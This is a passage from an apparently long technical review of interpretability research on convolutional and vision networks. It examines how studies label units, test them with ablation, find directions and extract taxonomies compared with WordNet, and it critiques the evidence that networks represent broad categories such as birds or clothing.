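Ferreira dos Santos's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (2025), gives the same counts but describes the check in more detail. He cropped each Visual Genome photograph to the part that showed the relation and ran only the crop through the network. This makes it less likely that a unit was responding to something elsewhere in the photograph, but the crop still shows both objects. He also says that requiring a relation to pass more than once is arbitrary.

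Other lists of ten concepts in the thesis cast doubt on whether a concept's place in the top ten means that the network has detected it. For a photograph of someone smoking, the list includes hand and person, but also dog, bed, bathtub, airplane and car. The photograph is unlikely to show all of these. For a photograph from the class "fixing a car", the graph gave 30 candidates, and the two that passed were "person has a hand" and "wheel is part of a bicycle". The unit labelled "bicycle" may simply respond to wheels or metal frames.

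For a photograph of people applauding, three relations passed the check, including both "arm is part of a chair" and "arm is part of a person". Both rely on the same concept, "arm", so the check does not show whether the network responded to a chair's arm or a person's.

A later experiment in the thesis tested whether lists of concepts and relations were enough to identify an image's class. Ferreira dos Santos used a new labelling method, in which he asked GPT-4 for features associated with each class and used CLIP-Dissect to match them to units. A program then learned rules from the ten top-ranked labels for each image. One possible rule was that an image with "body strength" and "gloves" shows someone riding a bike.

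With 4,000 training images, the rules classified 20.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 9.3% of Action40 images correctly. Guessing would give about 10% and 2.5%. A linear classifier using the units' activations reached 67.5% and 71.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, since a list of ten labels leaves out most of the information in the activations. It still shows that these labels and relations are a poor substitute for what the units encode. Ferreira dos Santos attributes part of the failure to labels that apply almost everywhere, such as "shaped object", and to irrelevant ones, such as "fresh vegetables" for the class "watching TV".

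### Parts from a knowledge base

*HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) uses part relations to decide what to test, and does not look for a separate unit for each part. For a class such as horse, it takes the visible parts from a knowledge base. If the knowledge base doesn't include the class, it uses the nearest broader category in WordNet that the knowledge base does include, so a seagull gets the parts listed for birds. It drops any part that lies entirely inside another, such as a mouth inside a head.

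Next, they collect images of each part by cropping photographs from PASCAL-Part or searching the web for phrases such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a reddish-brown horse). They train a new classifier to tell the parts of one class apart, using the fixed convolutional layers of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They then use Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap of where this classifier detects each part. Finally, they cover the strongest 17% of the heatmap with grey and measure how much VGG16's score for the whole class falls.

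The part classifiers worked well, with an average F1 of 0.90 for 13 PASCAL-Part classes and 0.70 for 81 ImageNet classes. (Dibitonto and colleagues adjusted the F1 to make classes with different numbers of parts comparable.) The heatmaps were also roughly in the right place. A part's heatmap gives a random pixel on the part a higher value than a random pixel elsewhere about 74% of the time. A heatmap for the whole object does so 66% of the time.

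Covering one part reduced the class score by an average of 49% on PASCAL-Part and 42% on ImageNet. Covering the most important part in each image reduced it by 82% and 73%, respectively. These percentages cannot be added together as shares of the score, because four parts at 49% each would total almost 200%.

This is better evidence than a link between labels, because the prediction could have failed. A knowledge base lists a tail as part of a horse whether or not VGG16 uses tails. Covering the most important part reduced the score by 95% on average for Persian cats but by only 23% for zebras, perhaps because a zebra's stripes are visible all over its body.

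The results still give little evidence about tail as a category that animals share. Dibitonto and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each class, so the one for horse tails never had to recognise a dog's tail. Head, tail and legs often caused large drops for animals, but the network could be using different features for each animal's tail. A direct test would be to train a classifier on the tails of some animals and check whether it finds the tails of others.

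The covered area also doesn't match the part exactly. Heatmaps for neighbouring parts, such as a sorrel's legs and hooves, can be almost the same, and some include the ground. Dibitonto and colleagues showed that their combined heatmaps beat a random order of covering the image. To show that a particular part matters, they would also need to cover an equally large area of the same animal outside that part.

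### Many units under one label

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* labels units in a ResNet50v2 without annotated outlines. It crops the images that most activate each unit to the relevant region, then passes the crops, usually about 30 per unit, through a version of CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It averages the vectors of each unit's crops and gives the unit the closest label from a list, or no label if none fits better than an empty phrase.

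The list contains broad words such as "animal", "mammal" and "bird", and narrower ones such as "dog" and "duck". Grouping units by label puts over a hundred under "dog", as expected given how many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. The size of the group mostly reflects how much of the layer is involved in recognising dogs, since each unit could respond to a different breed or type of fur.

The paper compares the newer network with an older ResNet50, which has a unit that does not fit under any one parent category. The unit is for something like the strings of a mop, and the older network uses it to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The two look alike, although a taxonomy places them far apart. In the newer network, the corresponding unit is specific to the dog.

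The paper notes that units with similar meanings may do different jobs. The stripes of a zebra and those of a striped boarfish are similar concepts, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart might use them very differently.

SemanticLens also estimates how much each group contributes to a particular output. For the class ox, the contributing groups include one for wheels, because many training photographs show oxen pulling carts. A unit labelled "long fur" depends on a grass group in the layer below, which suggests that the unit responds to long-haired animals on grass. Researchers who looked only for relations already in a knowledge graph would miss both connections.

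### Evidence that does not come from the labels

To test the links in the example with 100 units, a researcher could compare the average correlation between the units' activations in the 435 animal pairs with the average in the remaining 4,515 pairs. Because the 435 pairs come from only 30 units, they are not independent, so the researcher should compare their average with the averages obtained by shuffling the labels many times.

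Correlated activity can have other causes, though. People often wear shirts and trousers together, so two units that each respond to only one garment will still be active for the same photographs. Units labelled "dog" and "animal" will also tend to be active together, because every dog counts towards both labels. Testing a unit on members of the category other than the one it is named after is more informative. If a robin unit responds more to hens than to cars in photographs without robins, it responds to something that birds share, though this could still be feathers or a background of leaves.

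Weights can show whether one unit contributes to another. In most convolutional layers, every unit has a weight to every unit in the next layer, so a connection between two units means little by itself. The researcher has to check whether the weights to a bird unit are more positive from robin and hen units than from other units. The arrangement of the weights can even be evidence for a part relation, which is the kind of evidence the bicycle example lacks. The car unit that Olah and colleagues studied responds to windows above wheels, and a loose wheel beside a car would not fit that pattern.

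Correlated activity and positive weights do not show that the network depends on the group. A researcher can test this by switching off all 30 animal units and comparing the damage with that from switching off 30 equally active units with other labels. If the group stands for animals in general, switching it off should also impair recognition of animals that are not among the 30 labels. Massidda and Bacciu removed their clothing group and measured the influence between linked directions, so the links are not their only evidence.

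## Removing units to test whether a group does any work

A unit can respond to birds without affecting what the network does with a picture of a bird. The next layer may give it weights close to zero, or other units may carry the same information. Researchers use ablation to check whether the network relies on a unit. They switch off one or more units, run the test images again and see how far accuracy falls.

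### How ablation works

Researchers usually switch off a unit by setting its output to zero for every image, without changing the other units or retraining the network. They then measure accuracy for each class separately, because a large drop in one class can barely change the overall accuracy. In a network with 365 classes, a fall from 60% to zero in one class lowers the overall accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points.

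A fall in accuracy after a unit is removed shows that the trained network relied on it. The absence of a fall is harder to interpret, since other units may have compensated. Setting a unit's output to zero can also cause errors unrelated to what the unit detects. If the output is close to 5 for almost every image, for example, training has adjusted the later layers to that value, and a zero can disrupt them. Replacing the output with its average over many images avoids this problem.

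It also matters which classes lose accuracy when a group is removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none. Removing a group that contains a few generally important units would impair the recognition of most classes, not only birds.

### Single units and the classes that depend on them

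Earlier ablation experiments had suggested that units selective for one class matter little for overall accuracy, which cast doubt on the value of studying such units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the effect of removing units on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

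They also removed a wheel unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and the three classes whose accuracy fell most were ones in which wheels are an important part. This is some evidence that a network uses one unit for a part that several classes share. But this is only one example, and with 50 test images per class, each image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed sets of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much damage each did when removed alone. They then tested how well the network could tell that class from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the results were:

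| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units barely changed the network's overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes, with accuracy averaging 53.0% after each class's top 20 units were removed. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on new ones, so they did not just pick units that happened to matter for the test images.

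The four most important units for the ski resort class detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. All four things occur at ski resorts, but no narrow WordNet category contains them all. A group of units chosen by importance for a class can therefore differ greatly from one chosen by the relations between labels, which is a reason to test taxonomic groups directly.

### The clothing group

Massidda and Bacciu made such a test on their group of 27 AlexNet units with clothing labels. The network had learned to name 365 kinds of scene, so they measured the damage to scene classes. They used top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring answers. As a control, they removed only the units for jersey, the most common concept in the group. These are the five largest drops in each case:

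| Scene class | All 27 units removed | Only the jersey units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing store | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gift shop | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Dressing room | 0.05 | – |
| Fabric store | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Closet | 0.03 | – |
| Hardware store | – | 0.03 |
| Castle | – | 0.02 |

After the full removal, four of the five most damaged classes are places where clothes or cloth are the main thing visible. The labels alone could not have guaranteed this result, so it is better evidence than the links in the graph.

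Massidda and Bacciu describe the damage from removing the jersey units as smaller and less focused on related classes. The table supports this, but the control removes only part of the group, so we would expect less damage anyway. The main text does not give the number of jersey units. If there were 17, they would make up 63% of the group and cause 63% of the damage to clothing stores (0.05 out of 0.08). The units with other labels would then have added damage only in proportion to their number.

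The differences are also small. Bau and colleagues' validation set has 100 images per scene class, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.05 is three photographs. Fabric stores even lost slightly more when only the jersey units were removed.

The network also does not seem to depend heavily on the group. Zhou and colleagues removed units from their scene-trained AlexNet one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the 27 clothing units lowered accuracy on clothing stores by only eight points. The comparison is rough, because top-5 accuracy is a more forgiving measure and Massidda and Bacciu did not choose their units by how much their removal reduces accuracy. Still, much of what the network uses to recognise a clothing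 store must lie outside this group.

### Controls of equal size

The main text reports no control that removes 27 other units. At least three such controls would be useful, each with the same number of units from each layer as the clothing group:

- **Random units** would show how much clothing stores suffer from the loss of any 27 units. The answer is probably very little, since Zhou and colleagues found a negligible change in class accuracy when they removed random sets from one layer.
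- **Units with unrelated labels**, such as kinds of vehicle, would show whether the damage depends on the labels. Units that match a label well may simply be more important than the rest. If the vehicle units damaged car parks and spared clothing stores, this explanation would fail.
- **Units that are just as active on pictures of clothing stores** but have no clothing label would show whether the label adds anything to the activity.

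The layers have to match because one unit out of 256 in a convolutional layer is likely to matter more than one out of 4,096 in a fully connected layer.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made comparisons of this kind in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. They placed pairs of objects on a neutral background and fine-tuned an InceptionV1 to recognise 20 combinations, such as a tabby cat with pajamas. The objects came from ten ImageNet classes, and each appeared in several combinations, much as a wheel appears on several kinds of vehicle. For each object, they chose a fixed number of units in each of the last three layers, based on how active the units were and how strongly they affected units in neighbouring layers.

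They then blocked the signal from the chosen units in the first of these layers to those in the second. Accuracy fell sharply for combinations that contained the object and rose slightly for the others. Blocking the same number of random units, or the units with the largest weights, had almost no effect. Blocking the most active units did some damage, but much less than blocking the chosen ones. Many of the most active units were therefore not the ones that mattered most for accuracy, which activations alone would not have shown.

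After the researchers blocked the units for sports cars, the network divided its predictions for a sports car with a loafer roughly equally among all the combinations that contained a loafer. These errors show that the network had lost the information about the car but not about the loafer. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown whether the network had lost only the information about the car or was failing more generally.

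Comparing groups with each other is another way to check that the damage is specific. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. They found units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other images, and confirmed these preferences on a second set of images. To measure recognition, they trained a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on top of the network.

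The researchers switched off one group of units at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes. The correlation between two groups' changes averaged only 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21, so different groups mattered for different classes. Because the groups came from the units' responses and not from a taxonomy, this result depends less on labels than the clothing experiment does. But it shows only that the groups have different effects. Units that respond to faces might still be detecting some feature that faces share with other things.

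### Influence between directions

Massidda and Bacciu also measured whether one part of a group affects another, using the directions they had trained rather than single units. If v is the direction for vertebrate in one layer, and a later layer has a direction for placental, the measure shows whether adding a little more of v to the first layer would raise the activation of the later direction.

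A directional derivative answers this without actually changing the network. If f(x) stands for the first layer's activations for image x, and h for the part of the network that turns them into the later direction's activation map, the derivative is

g(x) = v · ∇h(f(x))

The gradient ∇h describes how sensitive the later activation is to each value in the first layer. Multiplying it by v gives the effect of a small step in the direction of v. A positive value at some location means that the step would raise the later direction's activation there. Massidda and Bacciu count the locations that show the later concept, c′, and subtract one half:

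influence = (area of c′ where g > 0) / (area of c′) − 0.5

The score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that the effect is positive on exactly half of the area. For vertebrate and placental, the score was 0.368, so the effect was positive on 86.8% of the area that shows placental mammals. The table gives the other scores they report for two layers in the last block of ResNet-18:

| Earlier direction | Influence on animal | Influence on placental |
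|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.114 | 0.210 |
| Vertebrate | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| Placental | 0.061 | 0.259 |

All six scores are positive, as were those in the other groups they examined. As a control, they replaced the concepts in a group with random ones, and the average score fell to zero. The measure is therefore not biased towards positive values, and related concepts seem to support each other more than random pairs do.

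The control does not show that the relation in WordNet is the reason for the positive influence. The masks of these three concepts are so similar that their directions detect almost the same pixels, and two such directions in neighbouring layers would probably influence each other positively whatever the pixels showed. A stricter control would measure the influence between directions trained on an arbitrary mixture, such as boats and lamps.

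The pattern in the table also doesn't follow the taxonomy closely. The earlier vertebrate direction has about three times as much influence on the later animal direction as the earlier animal direction does. The vertebrate direction may raise many later activations. The score counts only locations that show the later concept, so we can't use it to tell whether the same step also raises the placental direction on pictures of cars.

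The score also ignores the size of the effect, so a tiny increase at every location would give the maximum of 0.5. It measures the effect of a small addition to the layer, which may not predict the effect of removing the direction altogether. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) builds this kind of check into the grouping, linking units across layers only after assessing whether one depends on the other and whether their meanings match.

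### Does the group stand for the category?

The clothing experiment supports the conclusion that the group matters for recognizing scenes with clothes, but it is much weaker evidence that the group represents clothing as a category. Removing the group would do the same damage if it were a collection of separate detectors for shirts, sweaters and trousers, since a clothing store contains all of them. It would also do the same damage if some of the units responded to hanging or folded cloth, which would explain why the network got worse at recognizing fabric stores too.

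Testing members of the category that weren't used to choose the units could separate these possibilities. Bau and colleagues did something similar with a single unit that matched the label "airplane" in a network that had learned only scenes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, whose images and classes were new to the network. A simple threshold on its activation separated airliners and warplanes from other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the label holds for new images, but the test didn't measure whether the network needs the unit's responses.

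An experiment on birds could combine the two ideas. A researcher would take an ImageNet network and twenty species of bird, choose 30 units by their responses to ten of the species, switch them off, and measure the accuracy for all twenty. If the accuracy was 80% for every class beforehand, the results might look like this:

| What the removed units stand for | Species used to choose the units | Held-out species | Other animals | Vehicles |
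|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species each | 50% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Birds in general | 55% | 56% | 79% | 80% |
| Animals in general | 55% | 56% | 57% | 80% |
| Nothing in particular | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The numbers are invented. The important comparison is between the first two columns. If the units are separate detectors for the ten chosen species, removing them should barely affect the held-out species. The effect might be slightly larger for a held-out species that closely resembles a chosen one, so the researcher should hold out whole families, such as all the owls, rather than single species.

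The network's errors would help here, as they did with the sports cars. If the network lost the information that separates birds from other things, it should start to mistake robins for squirrels or toy kites. If it lost only the details that separate one bird from another, it should mistake robins for other birds.

A group of units that responds to feathers would also produce the result in the second row of the table. Researchers could check for this with silhouettes of birds, provided the intact network can recognise them. If removing the units impairs recognition of ordinary photographs but not of silhouettes, the units probably carry information about feathers rather than about birds in general.

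The same approach would work for the clothing group, but the network classifies scenes, so the researcher cannot directly measure its accuracy on coats. The researcher could instead leave coats and skirts out of the masks for clothing and garment, label the units again, remove the resulting group, and test the network on photographs of clothing stores that show only coats and skirts. If the group represents clothing in general, accuracy on these photographs should fall about as much as it does on photographs of stores full of shirts and sweaters.

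## Category structure across whole layers

A network can distinguish birds from everything else even if no single unit does. For example, fifty units might each respond to a few kinds of bird and several unrelated things. None would pass a test for "bird", but their combined pattern of activity could still differ between birds and everything else. To find such patterns, researchers either search for a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units, or check whether the network's responses to different classes form a tree like WordNet's.

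### Superposition and directions

The main reason to look beyond single units is that some are polysemantic, like the unit Olah and colleagues found that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain why superposition might produce such units. Natural images contain more features worth detecting than a layer has units. A layer of N units can have only N directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions spreads each feature over several units, so each unit takes part in several features.

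Two units are enough to show the idea:

| Image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Boat | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Car and boat | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Unit 1 responds equally to birds and cars, and unit 2 equally to birds and boats, so both look polysemantic. Their sum is a direction, and a threshold of 3 on it separates birds from cars and from boats. The last row shows that a car next to a boat gives the same sum as a bird, but this causes few errors if cars and boats rarely appear together.

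O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split polysemantic units into directions. They studied a layer of 2,048 units near the output of an Inception V3 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and recorded the average activation of all 2,048 units on each image. They then grouped images with similar activations and averaged the activations in each group to get a direction. One unit responded to both apples and sports scenes, and the method gave a separate direction for each. Eight people, three of them experts, could always pick out an image that did not belong with the others for a direction.

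Another unit responded to underwater scenes. The method returned a single direction for this unit under a looser requirement for how similar the images in a group must be. Under a stricter requirement, it returned one direction for scuba divers and another for general underwater scenes such as coral. Whether a researcher finds one broad category or two narrower ones can therefore depend on this setting, much as the groups of labels in the knowledge-graph studies depended on the similarity threshold.

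### Whether directions are easier to interpret

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units and directions in a larger experiment. They chose 80 units from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and broke down the layer's activations for these images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

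Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that activated it least, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In a second version, the researchers tried to draw the weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, moving up WordNet to wider categories where necessary. This made it harder to succeed just by noticing, for example, that only one set showed monkeys. A third version added generated images. The researchers analysed responses from 138, 133 and 122 people in the three versions, respectively.

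| Version | Correct for units | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Generated images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The advantage of directions was statistically significant in all three versions and grew with depth. Removing a direction also lowered the network's class score more than removing a unit did, except in the earliest block. Part of that difference may arise because a direction usually accounts for more of a layer's activity than one unit does.

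Klindt and colleagues also found that directions had an advantage, but only in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The advantage was largest when they judged image similarity by colour and smaller when they used class labels. An early layer is unlikely to encode a category such as bird, so Colin and colleagues' results for deep layers are more relevant.

Those results show only that directions are easier to interpret, not that they represent broader categories. Nine robins look more alike than a mixture of robins, hens and ostriches, so replacing a unit that responded to all birds with a direction for robins would probably raise participants' scores while losing the superordinate category. Colin and colleagues regard the task as a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without understanding what the images have in common.

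### Directions trained to detect a category

Researchers can also choose a category first and search for a direction that detects it. Massidda and Bacciu did this for each annotated or propagated concept c, choosing the weights v that minimise

Σ_x Σ_p loss(f(x)_p · v, L_c(x)_p)

Here f(x)_p is the list of the layer's activations at location p of image x, and L_c(x)_p is 1 if the concept's mask covers that location and 0 otherwise. They used four fifths of the images to find v and the rest to score it. They weighted images differently in training to compensate for many concepts being rare.

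The directions matched concepts better than single units did. The share of propagated concepts among the matches grew as Massidda and Bacciu raised the required F1 score, but this may only reflect F1's bias towards concepts that cover a large area.

There is also a more general reason why finding a direction for bird may mean little. Let m₁, m₂, …, m_k be the average activations of a layer for k different classes. If these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a v for which

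v · m_i = 1 for every class in the chosen group, and v · m_i = 0 for every other class

A layer that has a direction for robin, hen and ostrich also has one for any other group, such as robin, teapot and fire engine. In the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, the layer had 1,568 values for only 30 categories, so the category averages were very likely linearly independent. Individual images vary around their category average, which makes some groups harder to detect than others. A direction for birds is therefore evidence of a bird category only to the extent that it works better than directions for arbitrary groups of the same size.

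Held-out species are a useful test here too, because a direction trained on robins and teapots has no reason to respond to fire engines.

### A taxonomy extracted from correlations

Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, do not train a detector for each category. They build a tree from the network's activity and then compare the whole tree with WordNet. The method has four steps:

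1. **Build a graph of correlations.** Every neuron in the network becomes a node, including the output neurons for the classes. For a convolutional layer, the average over a unit's map counts as its activation. Two nodes are linked if their activations over a set of test images have a rank correlation above 0.3.
2. **Turn the nodes into vectors.** An embedding algorithm (Node2Vec or FastRP) gives similar vectors to nodes with similar positions in the graph. The neurons for robin and hen should therefore end up close together if they are linked to many of the same hidden units.
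3. **Cluster the vectors.** The program starts with each vector in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one remains. The order of the merges forms a tree.
4. **Name the clusters.** The program matches WordNet categories to clusters and removes clusters without a match.

To match a cluster C with a category t, the program uses an F-score, which is the F1 measure with items in place of pixels:

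F(C, t) = 2 × N_{C,t} / (N_C + N_t)

N_C is the number of items in the cluster, N_t the number in the category, and N_{C,t} the number in both. If a cluster contains eight of ten birds and two other items, its F-score for bird is 2 × 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.8. The program assigns names to all the clusters together to maximize the overall fit.

Horta and colleagues then compare the links in the extracted tree with those in WordNet, again using an F-score. The direct score counts only links between a category and the one immediately above it. The transitive score also counts links to all higher categories. In WordNet, the category directly above German shepherd is shepherd dog, so a link from German shepherd straight to dog is wrong on the direct score but right on the transitive one.

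Suppose the correct tree has robin and hen under bird, dog and cat under mammal, and both bird and mammal under vertebrate. It has six direct links and four indirect ones, or ten in all. If the extracted tree lacks bird and puts robin and hen directly under vertebrate, only three of its five direct links are correct, so its direct score is 2 × 3 / (6 + 5) = 0.55. Counting indirect links, it has seven links, all correct, so its transitive score is 2 × 7 / (10 + 7) = 0.82. WordNet's many intermediate levels can therefore lower a network's direct score considerably.

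These are the best scores for ImageNet, with ranges across the two embedding algorithms:

| Network | Transitive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.02–0.03 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.44–0.47 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.48–0.50 |
| ResNet-152, trained with the hierarchy | 0.43–0.46 | 0.49–0.53 |

Transitive scores are lower here, unlike in the example, probably because a mistake high in the tree affects everything below it. If the extracted tree puts bird under artifact, every species of bird gets a wrong link to artifact.

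### What the untrained network shows

An untrained network, with random weights, already has a direct score of 0.22, so a score of 0.50 after training does not show that training produced about half of WordNet's structure. The naming step probably causes the untrained network's score. Suppose that robin is the only thrush among the classes and that a random tree joins it with teapot. This cluster has an F-score of 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 for thrush, so it may well get that name. The extracted tree then contains a correct link between robin and thrush, along with a wrong one between teapot and thrush, although the network has not been trained.

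The transitive scores are better evidence because they are close to zero in untrained networks and at least 0.34 in trained ones. Random trees rarely get the higher levels right, so the method alone cannot explain the trained networks' scores.

However, comparison with an untrained network does not show whether a trained network groups birds by more than their looks. Only training ties each output neuron to a class, so the untrained network's "robin" neuron has no connection with robins, and its tree is little more than a random arrangement of class names. A better baseline would use real photographs of each class but no training on labels. For example, one could average the untrained network's hidden activations over the photographs of each class and build a tree from those averages. Simple measurements of colour and texture could serve as another baseline.

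Horta and colleagues also compared how close two classes are in WordNet with how similar their vectors are. For the ImageNet networks trained without the hierarchy, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.54. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it was between 0.09 and 0.36. The trees for CIFAR-100 also had lower transitive scores. Ordinary trained networks scored 0.24 to 0.38, and the untrained one scored 0.13. Because the graph includes neurons from the whole network, these results don't show which layers contain the structure.

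### Training with the hierarchy

Horta and colleagues explicitly trained the last network in the table on the hierarchy. Following an idea from Alsallakh and colleagues, they added branches between the blocks of the ResNet and trained them to predict broader groups of classes. This raised the transitive score by 0.02 with one embedding algorithm and 0.06 with the other, and the direct score by 0.01 and 0.03, respectively.

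Both gains over the ordinary ResNet-152 were statistically significant for ImageNet, but only the transitive gain over the ordinary ResNet-18 was significant for CIFAR-100. The tests compared scores from different embedding and clustering settings, so they show that the significant gains don't depend on one particular setting, but not that they would reappear if someone trained the networks again.

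Even a network that learned the wider groups scored only 0.46, so much of the gap to a perfect score may come from the method or from WordNet's intermediate levels. Relative to 0.46, an ordinary ResNet-152's score of 0.40 is fairly high.

### How the level of the training labels matters

Ahn and colleagues varied the labels while keeping the images and the architecture the same. They trained convolutional networks on 30 basic categories, on the ten superordinate categories that contain them, or on both in either order. The results suggest that the images determine much of the structure. A linear classifier could identify the 30 basic categories with an accuracy of 0.80 from the layer of the network trained only on superordinate labels. Each superordinate category contained three basic ones, so a layer that encoded only the superordinate categories would have allowed an accuracy of about a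 third.

They also measured how well the categories separated, by comparing the distances between categories with the spread within them. Higher values mean better separation:

| Training labels | Superordinate categories | Basic categories |
|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Superordinate only | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 1.20 | 1.79 |

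None of the differences between training schemes was significant. But with only ten superordinate categories, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and the network trained only on basic labels had the lowest value for superordinate categories.

The labels made a clearer difference to other properties. The network trained on superordinate labels first and basic labels second best recognised noisy and blurred images. Its pattern of similarities between categories also correlated best with that in the visual cortex of three people, averaging 0.54, compared with 0.50 for basic labels only and 0.42 for superordinate labels only. Ahn and colleagues also cite Peterson and colleagues (2018), who found that training on basic labels, alone or after subordinate ones, gave representations a more semantic structure. ImageNet's labels are mostly subordinate, so they may be a poor choice for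 producing broad categories, even if some structure appears regardless.

### Clusters of classes in VGG16

*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* found clusters of classes using only the first fully connected layer of VGG16. Each class's vector reflects how often each unit was active for that class's training images, regardless of how strongly.

The study displayed these vectors with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat plot. The cluster of living things divided into smaller groups, and the study concludes that VGG16 has learned a hierarchy of concepts. The plot suggests some grouping, but t-SNE preserves neighbours better than larger distances, so it is an unreliable guide to the upper levels of a hierarchy. The study also relied on visual inspection, with no clustering score or comparison with an untrained network, so its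 evidence is weaker than that of Horta and colleagues.

An experiment in the same study compared single units with patterns across the layer. Strongly activating the unit most often active for a class raised the probability of that class by about 0.000001. Keeping the units most typical of the class and switching off the others raised it by 0.19, while keeping randomly chosen units instead had almost no effect. The comparison is uneven because the first intervention changes one unit and the second changes much of the layer. The experiment also used ImageNet's narrow classes, so it doesn't show that a wider category has its own pattern.

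### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given any categories. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations x as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′z + b′

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

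The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and there can be many more features than units, as superposition would require.

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared such features from DINOv2 with WordNet. DINOv2 is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, whereas a convolutional network uses small sliding filters. DINOv2 learned without labels, so any categories in it must have come from the images.

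For each feature, Olson and colleagues listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the fraction of the ImageNet classes in that category that activate it. In layer 24, one feature responded to seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, so the narrowest category containing all seven has 59 ImageNet classes.

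In layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1. They included features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. This is the most direct evidence of superordinate categories among these studies, but 90 is less than 1% of the autoencoder's 12,288 features. Full coverage is also much easier to reach for a small category. The whale feature, for example, involves just two kinds, orcas and grey whales, and two similar-looking classes can make up the whole of such a category.

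Coverage can also understate how well a feature matches a category. If a feature responded to all 59 birds and to airliners, the narrowest category containing those classes would include most of ImageNet, and the feature's coverage would be around 0.06, half the score of the feature that responded to only seven birds. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a single odd class can lower the score too much.

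They claim in their discussion that early layers match the hierarchy better, but they found the opposite. The part of the early layers they studied contained almost no information about the image, and features with high coverage became more common with depth.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a different taxonomy, the tree of species in iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Its Matryoshka autoencoder arranges features in nested groups, so that the smallest group has to capture as much as possible. The groups had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, the study took the 16 images that activated it most and averaged, over all pairs, the depth in the tree of the two species' closest common ancestor.

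| Group of features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of the common ancestor | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

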